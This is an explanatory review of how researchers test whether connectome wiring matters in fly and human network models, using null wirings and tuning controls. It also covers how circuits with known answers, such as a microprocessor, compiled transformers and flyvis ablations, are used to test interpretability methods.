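A common way to make a null wiring is to swap the targets of two connections at a time. The connections A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs (its degree), but after many swaps its partners are random. Other methods keep either less or more of the original wiring.

| Null wiring | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
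| Naive random graph | The numbers of neurons and connections | Everything else, including each neuron's degree |
| Column shuffle | Each neuron's outgoing weights | Which neurons receive them |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Its partners |
| Spatially constrained rewiring | Degrees, with swaps only between nearby neurons | Partners within a neighbourhood |
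| Identity shuffle | The full set of connection patterns | Which neuron has which pattern |
| Weight shuffle | Which neurons connect | The strength of each connection |

If a circuit's real wiring outperforms a null model, this shows only that something the null changed makes a difference. For example, a few neurons may have far more connections than the rest. A naive random graph spreads connections evenly, so the real wiring could outperform it because of these hubs, even if it makes no difference which neurons they connect to. Outperforming a degree-preserving null rules out this explanation, because that null keeps the hubs.

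Researchers usually test many null wirings and express the real wiring's lead in standard deviations:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here *s* is the score of the real wiring, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the null scores. If the real wiring scores 0.80 and the nulls average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.04, z is 2.5.

### Early learning in flyvis

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) started with an apparent advantage of the fly's wiring and tightened the controls one at a time. The networks were versions of flyvis, the model of the fly's motion vision, trained to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman compared their errors after only 5 and 10 training steps.

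| Starting parameters | Null wiring | Null's error minus connectome's, 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the connectome | Naive random | +0.184 | +0.058 |
| Random, the same for both | Naive random | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Random, the same for both | Degree-preserving | +0.0003 | −0.002 |

In the first comparison, both networks started with parameters that earlier training had adapted to the connectome. When both started from the same random values instead, the connectome's advantage disappeared. The naive random graph was still slightly more active than the connectome, but this difference also disappeared when the degree-preserving null replaced the naive graph. Across five rewired graphs with three random starts each, the average error after five steps was 0.516 for the connectome and 0.517 for the nulls.

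The published flyvis networks were trained for about 250,000 steps, so these results are weak evidence of what each wiring can eventually learn. Dhiman's networks may have learned hardly anything after five steps. A decoder that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5 if the software averages the errors in the two coordinates, as is common, or 1 if it adds them, as in Dhiman's formula. The degree-preserving null was also mild. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds stayed the same. The study removes the evidence for an early advantage but doesn't show that the wiring makes no difference.

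### Shortcuts from smell to movement

Degree-preserving rewiring can also give a null network an advantage that has little to do with the wiring under test. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated animals that searched for food in a two-dimensional world. Their brains were a compressed version of the FlyWire connectome, with 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells. Park evolved separate populations with this wiring and with null wirings for 600 generations.

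By the last test, the connectome populations had lower fitness than those with a column shuffle or degree-preserving rewiring, by 0.22 and 0.20 units respectively. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the smell receptors' output goes directly to descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Both randomizations raised this share to more than 10%. For example, if a smell receptor connects to neuron X and neuron Y connects to a descending neuron, swapping the two targets connects the receptor directly to the descending neuron. Reacting quickly to smell was useful in this world.

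Park then rewired only the interior of the brain, keeping every connection that left a sensory group or entered a descending group. Averaged over four versions of the world, the connectome's fitness differed from that of the rewired networks by +0.002 and −0.074. Both differences were within the 0.10 margin that Park had set for calling them equivalent.

Moving the shortcuts into the connectome confirmed the explanation. Average fitness rose from 2.37 to 2.93 as the shortcuts' share of the smell output rose to 10%. Park also rewired connections at the same boundary equally often without creating shortcuts. Fitness then stayed almost the same as with the original connectome, while populations with the full set of shortcuts scored 0.60 higher.

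The effects appeared late in evolution. Park's registered main measure was fitness averaged over the whole run, and on that measure the connectome did not differ detectably from any null. Park also found no sign that the animals learned which odours meant food, so a task that rewards such learning could favour different wiring.

### Separating connections from their weights

Rewiring a weighted network usually changes both which neurons connect and which connections are strong. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in human connectomes. These maps, made from brain scans, show connections between regions, not individual neurons. The researchers used each map as a reservoir, a network whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only a linear readout.

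They split the usual score into two terms:

(s − μ) / σ = (s̄ − μ) / σ + (s − s̄) / σ

s̄ is the average score of the real connections after the null's method has reassigned their weights. The first term on the right measures the effect of the connections, and the second measures the effect of the weights' original placement. In the earlier example, where z was 2.5, if s̄ is 0.77, then 1.75 of the 2.5 comes from the connections and 0.75 from the placement of the weights.

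In 200 adult connectomes, the placement of weights accounted for 28% to 75% of the real wiring's apparent advantage over randomized networks on a prediction task, depending on the null model. With the simplest null model that preserved each node's degree (its number of connections), correcting for weight placement lowered the average z-score from 0.98 to 0.70. On a memory task, the correction raised the score from −2.76 to 0.30, turning an apparent disadvantage into an advantage.

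Bertamini and colleagues found a larger wiring effect in 524 newborns, with an average z of 2.28 against the same type of null. The infants were born after 23 to 42 weeks of gestation, but gestational age explained less than 2% of the variation. However, an artificial small-world network, which has mostly local connections and a few long-range ones, did at least as well when it had the same size, number of connections and weights. The arrangement of the newborns' connections is therefore useful, but much simpler rules can produce an equally useful one.

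Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, set networks' starting weights from correlations in the activity of mouse cortical neurons, then trained all the connections. These networks learned three decision tasks better than networks that started with ordinary random weights. Breaking the match between each neuron's position and its weights made no significant difference, but redrawing the weights from the same overall distribution lowered performance. The benefit therefore depended on some pattern among the weights but not on their exact assignment to neurons.

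### Who gets the tuning

A carefully designed null can still lose unfairly if researchers tune the model only on the real wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examined this problem in models of three fly circuits. The study is a preprint from November 2026 that referees have not yet reviewed. Liu compared real and null wirings in three ways:

- With shared tuning, the modeller selects parameter settings at which the real wiring performs the task, then uses the same settings for the nulls.
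- With separate tuning, each wiring has its own best settings. Liu averaged the best five.
- With data-limited tuning, each wiring again has its own best settings, but only from those that physiological measurements allow.

Liu describes shared tuning as current practice. Its bias is easiest to see with two equally good wirings. In this invented example, each has an average score of 0.70 over four parameter settings:

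| Setting | "Real" wiring | Null wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose the modeller requires the real wiring to score at least 0.75. Only settings A and C pass, and in those the real wiring averages 0.85 and the null wiring 0.55. This advantage of 0.30 comes entirely from the selection. If the modeller tunes each wiring separately, both reach 0.9 and the advantage disappears.

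For scores that follow bell curves, Liu calculates the average size of this bias as

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ grows as the requirement becomes stricter, from about 0.80 if half the settings pass to about 1.75 if a tenth pass. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The false advantage is smaller when the same settings suit both wirings, because the selection then raises the null's scores too.

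The formula applies when the modeller selects settings by the same score that the comparison uses. In the fly models, the requirement for selecting settings could be a different score, so Liu measured the bias by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with others of the same kind. Shared tuning gave the wiring labelled "real" an average advantage in all six kinds of shuffle tested. This false advantage was about 0.016 in the mushroom-body model and reached 0.18 in the compass model.

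### A mirrored visual system

Parameters trained on the real wiring cause a similar problem, and in one flyvis test the right answer is nearly known. Liu reversed the spatial offset of every connection, so that input from the column above now came from the column below. This rotates the whole network by 180 degrees. With its original parameters and a decoder rotated to match, the rotated network performs on an image as the real network does on that image turned upside down. It can therefore achieve an error no higher than the real network's error on upside-down clips, which was typically within 0.07 of the real network's error on normal clips.

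For comparison, Liu scrambled the positions of the synapses but kept the total number between each pair of cell types. Scrambling ruins the spatial arrangement that motion detection needs, so a fair test should rank the mirrored network above the scrambled one.

| Wiring | Error with the real network's parameters | After 2,000 more training steps | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
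| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Destructively shuffled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

A program that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. With the borrowed parameters, the mirrored network had a higher error because its signals were still decoded as they had been before the reversal. It ranked below the destructive shuffle in all 50 published flyvis networks. More training narrowed the gap, but the mirrored network still ranked lower. Liu continued training one network to 100,000 steps, but the real wiring's performance got worse, and the ranking then depended on the stage of training at which the versions were compared.

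Brief retraining is therefore a biased test of a wiring, because the result still depends on how far the starting parameters are from a good solution. This supports Dhiman's objection to starting from parameters already trained on the connectome. Neither study compared the real and null wirings after full training from random values. Liu tried such training only on the real connectome, and the network did worse than most of the published ones, so it would not have been a sound basis for comparison.

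### The mushroom body: one result holds, another reverses

Liu built a model of the mushroom body with 5,177 Kenyon cells and 96 output neurons, using synapse counts from FlyWire. Unlike MothNet, it learns as the fly does, by weakening the synapses of active Kenyon cells when dopamine arrives. The model learned one by one whether each of 60 odours was good or bad, and its score was the share it still got right at the end. Liu tested it with 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities, including the speed of learning and the share of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour.

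The table gives the real wiring's average lead over each null, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| What the null breaks | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, by shuffling them across cell types | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, by degree-preserving rewiring | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
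| Kenyon-cell outputs, by shuffling them within cell types | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment helped in every comparison. Rewiring the inputs to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99% of settings, which fits the theory that near-random input wiring can be changed without much effect on learning.

The advantage of the Kenyon cells' output wiring depended on a single unmeasured quantity, the share of active cells that are α′β′ cells. These are one of the fly's three main types of Kenyon cell and make up 17.7% of the total. In the model, their outputs were less useful for this task than those of the other types, so the real wiring did worse as they made up more of the active population. The null wirings that mixed outputs across types were hardly affected, because any active cell could have any type's connections.

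Experiments have found that α′β′ cells are the most excitable type, so their share of the active cells should be more than 17.7%. Liu used 17.7% as the lower limit for data-limited tuning. The real-wiring model usually learned well only below that limit, so shared tuning mostly selected settings that the animal probably doesn't have. Separate tuning gave every wiring an equal chance but had the same problem, because the real-wiring model's best scores were also below the limit.

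Imaging that Liu cites gives more direct evidence. An average odour activated about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. With the FlyWire cell counts, that is about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so about 44% of the active cells are α′β′. Liu ran another 120 settings in which this share was between 34% and 50%. The real-wiring model reached the required learning accuracy of 80% in only one of them, and its recall accuracy at the end was about 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The two null models that mixed outputs across types learned adequately in 34% and 28% of settings.

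Living flies learn odours with this wiring and, if the imaging is right, roughly this mix of active cells. A model with the same wiring and mix that cannot learn must therefore differ from the fly in some other respect, so its failure does not show that the fly's wiring is poor. Liu suggests that the model may lack inhibition specific to each cell type, or that its readout of the α′β′ cells may be wrong. The task may also differ too much from the conditions of the imaging experiments. The nulls' better scores show that shuffling can partly compensate for a fault in the model, not that shuffled wiring would help an animal.

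The reversal appeared again in a second set of 200 settings, for which Liu had written down predictions in advance. The real wiring led by 0.12 with shared tuning and trailed by 0.07 with data-limited tuning. The second figure is less certain, because the real-wiring model learned well in only 11 of the settings the data allowed. When Liu left out the differences in excitability between cell types in another version of the model, only 2% to 8% of the active cells were α′β′, and the real wiring did better. A modeller who made this ordinary simplification could reach the same misleading result without tuning anything.

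### The compass: a stronger case for the wiring

The fly's compass is a ring of EPG neurons in which a single bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The bump persists in darkness. PEN neurons push it around the ring when the fly turns, and Δ7 neurons inhibit the opposite side, which keeps the bump narrow. The order of the connections around the ring should therefore matter.

Liu simulated 155 of these neurons with FlyWire wiring, using 400 combinations of values for six unmeasured quantities. With the real wiring, the circuit held a bump in 42% of the combinations. Shuffling the connections between EPG and PEN neurons reduced this to 10%, and shuffling the Δ7 outputs reduced it to 5%. Fully rewired circuits never held a bump, even when the rewiring kept the number of connections between each pair of cell types. This model therefore needs more than a list of which cell types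 connect.

Separate tuning reduced the real wiring's lead but did not remove it. On a memory score where 1 is perfect, the real circuit reached 0.88, the two targeted shuffles 0.70 and 0.75, and the rewired circuits less than 0.29. The lead over the Δ7 shuffle fell from 0.42 with shared tuning to 0.13 with separate tuning, so most of the original lead came from the choice of settings. No independent measurements were available to limit the tuning.

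Other work shows that the measured wiring can work as a compass with little tuning. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) estimated the unknown parameters for each cell type instead of each neuron. Their network held a heading and updated it accurately at a range of turning speeds, although the measured wiring is much less regular than the ideal ring in theoretical models. This is good evidence that the wiring is sufficient given suitable cell properties, but not that other wirings would fail.

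Some rewired compasses do work if training can adjust each neuron separately. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Yad in which the real wiring held a heading with a median error of 1.7 degrees. It outperformed 29 of 30 random rewirings and 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. With so few rewirings to compare against, neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.065 and 0.23).

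The shuffled networks that held a heading represented it differently. The activity patterns for different headings formed a nearly round ring in a network with the real wiring, but a distorted loop in one with maximally shuffled wiring. This difference would not have been visible from task performance alone. Liu's rewired circuits probably failed completely because they had only six adjustable quantities and could not compensate neuron by neuron. A connectome does not show how much of this individual adjustment a living fly can make.

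Yad and Nabila also used another real compass as the "null". They trained networks on wiring maps from four flies, then moved each network's parameters to another fly's wiring. The median error rose from about 1 degree to between 82 and 92 degrees, where guessing gives 90. Shared tuning would therefore make one fly's working compass look useless because the parameters came from another fly. If a shuffled wiring fails with parameters tuned for the original wiring, that is weak evidence that the shuffle destroyed anything essential.

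The trained networks were extremely sensitive to small changes in their weights. Changing every weight by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. In recordings from living flies, the compass drifts only gradually in darkness, so the animal probably has some source of stability that these models lack. The wiring map is also uncertain. Using a different program to detect synapses in the same fly's brain images changed the measured circuit about 80% as much as the smallest difference between two flies.

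### Wiring effects that survive fairer tests

Training each wiring separately removes the bias of borrowed parameters, and it is practical for very small networks. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on each of the 65,536 rules that assign a yes or no to each combination of four yes-or-no inputs. They trained each wiring on each rule from ten random starts and counted the rules that each wiring could learn perfectly.

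Most wirings learned few rules. The number of connections did not fully explain the differences, since some sparse networks outperformed denser ones. Wirings with short cycles, in which a signal returns to the same neuron after two or three steps, generally learned more. In samples of larger networks, those with added short cycles also did better than networks without cycles and controls in which signals could reach the same neurons.

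Part of the benefit probably comes from how the networks received their input. The input set each neuron's activity only at the start, the readout came three steps later, and no neuron could connect to itself. A neuron without incoming connections therefore lost its input after one step, while a cycle could keep the information moving. Networks that receive input continuously might need cycles less. Even so, this is clear evidence that wiring can limit what a network can learn, however well training sets its weights.

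In Liu's fly models, the real wiring has clear advantages that hold up under every tuning method available for the circuit. These advantages depend on broad organization, specifically the separation of reward from punishment and the order of connections around the compass. Swapping individual Kenyon cells of the same type makes little difference. Liu therefore recommends null models that break one feature at a time. Completely rewiring the compass shows only that some part of its organization is necessary, while targeted shuffles show that the PEN connections and the Δ7 outputs each contribute.

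## Biological circuits as tests of interpretability methods

Besides shuffling a connectome to test its wiring, researchers can use a network with known parts to test interpretability methods. For most trained networks, they have no independent answer to check the results against, and neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, asks whether a method that splits the activity of dopamine neurons into components finds the true ones. A person usually has to label the components.

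Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools quickly find what they are looking for. She proposes testing the tools on artificial networks, where an experimenter can observe and change everything. A known answer to check a tool against can come from a machine that engineers designed, a network with a circuit built into it, or an experiment that removes every connection in a trained network, one at a time, and measures what happens. Flyvis, the model of the fly's motion vision, is small enough for such an experiment.

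### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, much as anatomists trace a connectome. The resulting simulation covers 3,510 transistors and can run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

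In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording first imitated a lesion study, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the simulated microprocessor still drew the first frame of each of three video games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two, and 186 for only one.

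No transistor specializes in a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Each is part of a simple component, such as a circuit that adds two numbers. A faulty adder may stop one game but not another just because only the first needs a particular sum while it starts up.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, the relationship between a cell's activity and a feature of the outside world. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the examples they show has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

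Other methods gave partly correct results. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed how transistors form gates, how gates form adders, or how adders help carry out instructions.

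The lesion results correctly identified those 186 transistors as necessary for starting just one of the games, but it would be a mistake to infer a part's function from its necessity. The same applies to artificial networks, where it is much easier to measure the effect of removing a part than to say what the part does.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, which Jonas and Kording cite, made a similar point earlier with a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist collects computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She has located a function but still does not know how the computer works.

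Neuroscientists disagreed about the microprocessor study. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the audience was split when Jonas presented it at a workshop, and some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* attributes the study's difficulties to lesioning one element at a time. The elements of a network influence one another, so damage in one place changes activity far away, and testing every element separately does not solve this problem. For instance, if two transistors can do the same job, lesioning them one at a time will reveal neither.

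Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that the games they ran on the chip made it do many things at once. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. But the chip was easier to study than a brain, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no limits on what an experimenter can record. If a method fails under those conditions, we need a specific reason to expect it to work better in an animal.

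### Planting a circuit

The microprocessor has a known design, but it is not a neural network, and Jonas and Kording did not score the methods numerically. Planting a known circuit in a neural network solves both problems. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each part of the network computes.

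One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "x a c x", an early layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. An interpretability method should identify these two layers and leave out the others, which do nothing.

Researchers often score such a test with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen part of the true circuit above a randomly chosen part outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 1 on all four Tracr programs tested.

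An interpretability method may get a perfect score only because the test was easy. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that Tracr networks are very different from trained networks, since most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. It instead proposes semi-synthetic transformers, which implement a known circuit but have weights and activations closer to those of ordinary trained models.

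Making a planted circuit more realistic can also make it less certain how the circuit works. Lindner and colleagues trained a step that compressed their networks' signals into fewer dimensions. The fraction-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 means a match. It had apparently encoded each token's target position as a single number instead of a set of categories, so the compiler's description of the network was no longer reliable. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

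### Three ways to ablate a connection

Dhawan chose a different source of known answers in *FlyHack*, a preprint from October 2026. Nobody planted a circuit in flyvis, but it has only 604 connection classes, each covering all the connections from one cell type to another. Dhawan could therefore ablate every class and measure the effect directly. The effect of ablating class *j* is

eⱼ = (M − M₋ⱼ) / M

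*M* is the intact model's estimate of motion in a chosen direction, and M₋ⱼ is the estimate without class *j*. If ablating a class lowers the estimate from 10 to 7, the class has an effect of 0.3.

The result depends on what takes the place of the missing current. Dhawan compared three replacements:

- **Zero:** the connection delivers nothing.
- **Held-out mean:** it delivers a constant current, averaged over clips that are not part of the test.
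- **Counterfactual:** it delivers the current recorded, frame by frame, during a different stimulus.

Suppose connection A delivers a current of 5 at two successive moments, while connection B delivers 1 and then 3. Zero ablation removes both currents. Mean ablation leaves A unchanged but gives B a constant 2, so B loses only its timing. If B delivers 3 and then 1 during another stimulus, counterfactual ablation substitutes those values and reverses B's timing. Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the connection at all, including the steady current that keeps a cell near its threshold. The other two methods test whether it depends on changes in that current.

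The mean current used for ablation must come from other clips. The mean from the clip under test varies with the clip, so it gives the network information about what it is supposed to be seeing. Dhawan also tried this mean, but only to show that the "ablated" network can then appear to detect motion even when no signal from the eye reaches its output.

### Estimating the effects with attribution

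Ablating 604 classes one at a time is practical in flyvis but not in a large language model with far more connections. An attribution method estimates all the effects together. Edge attribution patching calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each current, then assumes that a large change would have a proportional effect. For one connection, the estimate is

g₁(c₁ − r₁) + g₂(c₂ − r₂) + …

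where *c* is the actual current at each moment, *r* is the replacement current and *g* is the output's sensitivity to the current at that moment. For a connection class, the sum also covers all the neurons the class reaches. Dividing the total by *M* puts it on the same scale as the measured effect.

In the example, let the output's sensitivity to A be 0.2 at both moments, and its sensitivity to B be 0 and then 0.5. The estimates, before dividing by *M*, are:

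| Ablation | Replacement for A | Replacement for B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Held-out mean | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Connection A is more important than B under zero ablation but has no effect under the other two ablations. Both rankings are correct, but they measure the effects of different interventions. If a researcher estimates the effects of zero ablation and checks them against mean ablation, a good method will seem to fail.

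Dhawan measured how much this matters in ten flyvis models. One test used an ordinary moving grating (a pattern of stripes), and the other a grating whose light and dark stripes swapped as it moved. The table gives the average results for edge attribution patching. The rank correlation is 1 if the estimated and measured effects put all 604 classes in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column shows how many of the 20 most important classes appeared in the method's top 20.

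| Estimate made for | Checked against | Rank correlation | AUROC for the top 20 | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.94 | 10 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.96 | 11 |

Matching the estimate to the ablation raised the rank correlation with mean ablation from 0.13 to 0.87. Among the top 100 connections by measured effect, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.78, so the mismatch had not only misordered connections with negligible effects.

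The AUROC hardly changed, because the most important classes stand out under any of the three ablations. But when the true set is small, a high AUROC can still leave many other classes ranked above the important ones. With 20 important classes and 584 others, an AUROC of 0.93 means that about 40 of the others rank above a typical important one. Even the best version of the method missed about 7 of the true top 20. A researcher can therefore use attribution to list candidates without worrying much about the choice of replacement, but should ablate the candidates before claiming that they are the most important connections.

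Dhawan also tested integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to the connections as they are scaled in small steps from zero to full strength. This method takes more computation, but its rank correlation with mean ablation was only 0.48 when matched, probably because it scaled all 604 classes together, while each ablation affected only one.

A flawed answer key can also make a method look biased. When Dhawan used the clip's own average as the replacement, 56% to 63% of the important connections that attribution missed were inhibitory, which suggested that attribution was biased against inhibitory connections. With held-out means, the share fell to between 44% and 50%, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections. Dhawan had predicted the bias in writing before the analysis and reports that the evidence did not support it.

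### Why the top connections do not make a circuit

A researcher who knows the true effect of every connection can keep the most important ones, ablate the rest and test whether the model still works. Dhawan tried this with eight film clips of moving gratings. A reduced model counted as reproducing the full model's response to a clip if its output indicated nearly the same direction, with between half and twice the full model's strength, and its activity stayed within bounds.

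When Dhawan added connection classes in order of their true effects, the models needed a median of 320 of the 604 classes to reproduce six of the eight clips. When the order came from edge attribution patching, the median was all 604. Dhawan also tried adding whichever class helped most at each step, but no model reproduced six clips within 60 additions. Better attribution cannot make the set small, since even the true ranking required more than half the classes.

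Single ablations fail to predict what a group will do because connections depend on one another. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, measure this dependence for two neurons with

γ = D(both) − D(first) − D(second)

where *D* is the damage from removing one neuron or both, and the intact network has a damage of 0. If either neuron can do the job alone, removing one does no harm but removing both is fatal, so γ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A ranking by single effects would put both at the bottom, and a circuit made from the top of the ranking would lack both. If two neurons form a chain, removing either is fatal and removing both is no worse, so γ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Each then gets credit for the whole behaviour.

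A third problem is that the rest of the network is working during each measurement. A connection may be important because it passes on a signal from a cell that receives weak input from many others. If a researcher ablates all those weak inputs, the connection has no signal to pass on. Dhawan's experiments do not show how much each kind of dependence contributes in flyvis.

Mahdavi and colleagues found a strong case of the chain pattern in a simulator of walking. Other researchers had reduced its circuit to 148 neurons, including three interneurons, and removing any one of these interneurons stopped the model from walking adequately. The strongest pair had a γ of −0.89. All 24 randomly chosen pairs had a γ of exactly 0, so a search of random pairs would probably miss the important interactions.

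Dhawan found very small circuits, with a median of 4.5 connection classes, by replacing all other classes with their average current from the test clip. But only 3 of the 16 successful sets of classes contained any route from a photoreceptor to the decoder. In the other 13, the information about the stimulus came from the replacement currents. Checking that a signal can travel from input to output is a simple way to catch this mistake.

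### Several explanations that pass every test

A working circuit need not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a rule that gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two ways to compute it are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
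- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. For example, when both inputs are on, the first formula's intermediate step "A or B" is true, while both intermediate steps of the second formula are false. A researcher who looks inside the network should therefore be able to tell which formula it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies, one of which is to find a part of the network that works alone and then interpret its units. They found 85 such circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and on average they could label each circuit's units with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

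In the other strategy, a researcher starts with a formula and looks for units that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a possible match between steps and units, the researcher gives the units the activity they would have for another input and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each formula.

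Larger networks had more explanations. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

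These counts overstate the variety of explanations because Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible if they place the same formula in different units. Many of the circuits may also differ by only a connection or two. The tests used very small networks, although the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large ones should explain why. Two different formulas both passed a strict causal test in the same network, which is the more serious finding.

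Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if other explanations fit equally well. Finding out which computation the network really performs requires stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways.

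Tests with planted circuits are also harder to score when a network has more than one valid explanation, because a method could get a low score for finding a valid circuit other than the planted one. Measured ablations avoid this problem, because each connection has one effect once the researcher has chosen the stimulus and the replacement. But a list of 604 effects, like the list of necessary transistors in the microprocessor, doesn't explain the computation. A method that reproduces the list estimates the effects correctly but may not explain the computation either.

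### One wiring, 50 answers

The 50 trained Flyvis models share their wiring but not their mechanisms. When Dhawan silenced T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, the reduced network reproduced none of the eight clips in 18 models but still reproduced six of them in two others. However, the decoder reads T4 and T5 directly, so silencing them also removes 8 of its 34 input types. The experiment therefore cannot separate damage to the circuit from damage to the readout.

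To avoid the decoder, Dhawan looked for small groups of cell types that preserve the tuning of T4 and T5 themselves. A group passed if at least six of the eight subtypes kept roughly the same preferred direction and at least half their direction selectivity. Dhawan began with the photoreceptors, the first layer of cells behind them, and T4 and T5, then added up to 15 other types, choosing the most helpful each time.

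This search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of 7 additions. All 25 groups included Mi1, and 23 included TmY15, but otherwise they varied. The other 25 models may contain small circuits that this search could not find. The 32-cell-type motion pathway that anatomists describe passed in only 4 models. It still contained useful information, because random groups of the same size almost never preserved the tuning of even one subtype.

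How small a circuit looks also depends on whether the search selects whole cell types or individual connection classes. In six models, Dhawan took groups with four to nine added cell types, which brought 71 to 164 connection classes with them. Most of these classes were unnecessary, and only 13 to 31 remained after pruning. The criterion was also lenient. Only two of the six cell-type groups still passed when Dhawan also required the difference between a cell's responses to its preferred and opposite directions to stay between half and twice its original size.

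An interpretation of a single flyvis model may therefore be correct for that model and wrong for another with the same wiring. A fair test of an interpretability method should compare the method's results with ablations in the same model. A claim about flyvis in general should hold across the set of models.

### The model and the animal

Ablating all 604 classes gives the true effects in the model, which may differ from those in the fly. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise describe each of their results as a property of a simulator, not a measurement of an animal. If flyvis models the fly incorrectly, an attribution method could predict every ablation in flyvis perfectly and still be wrong about the fly.

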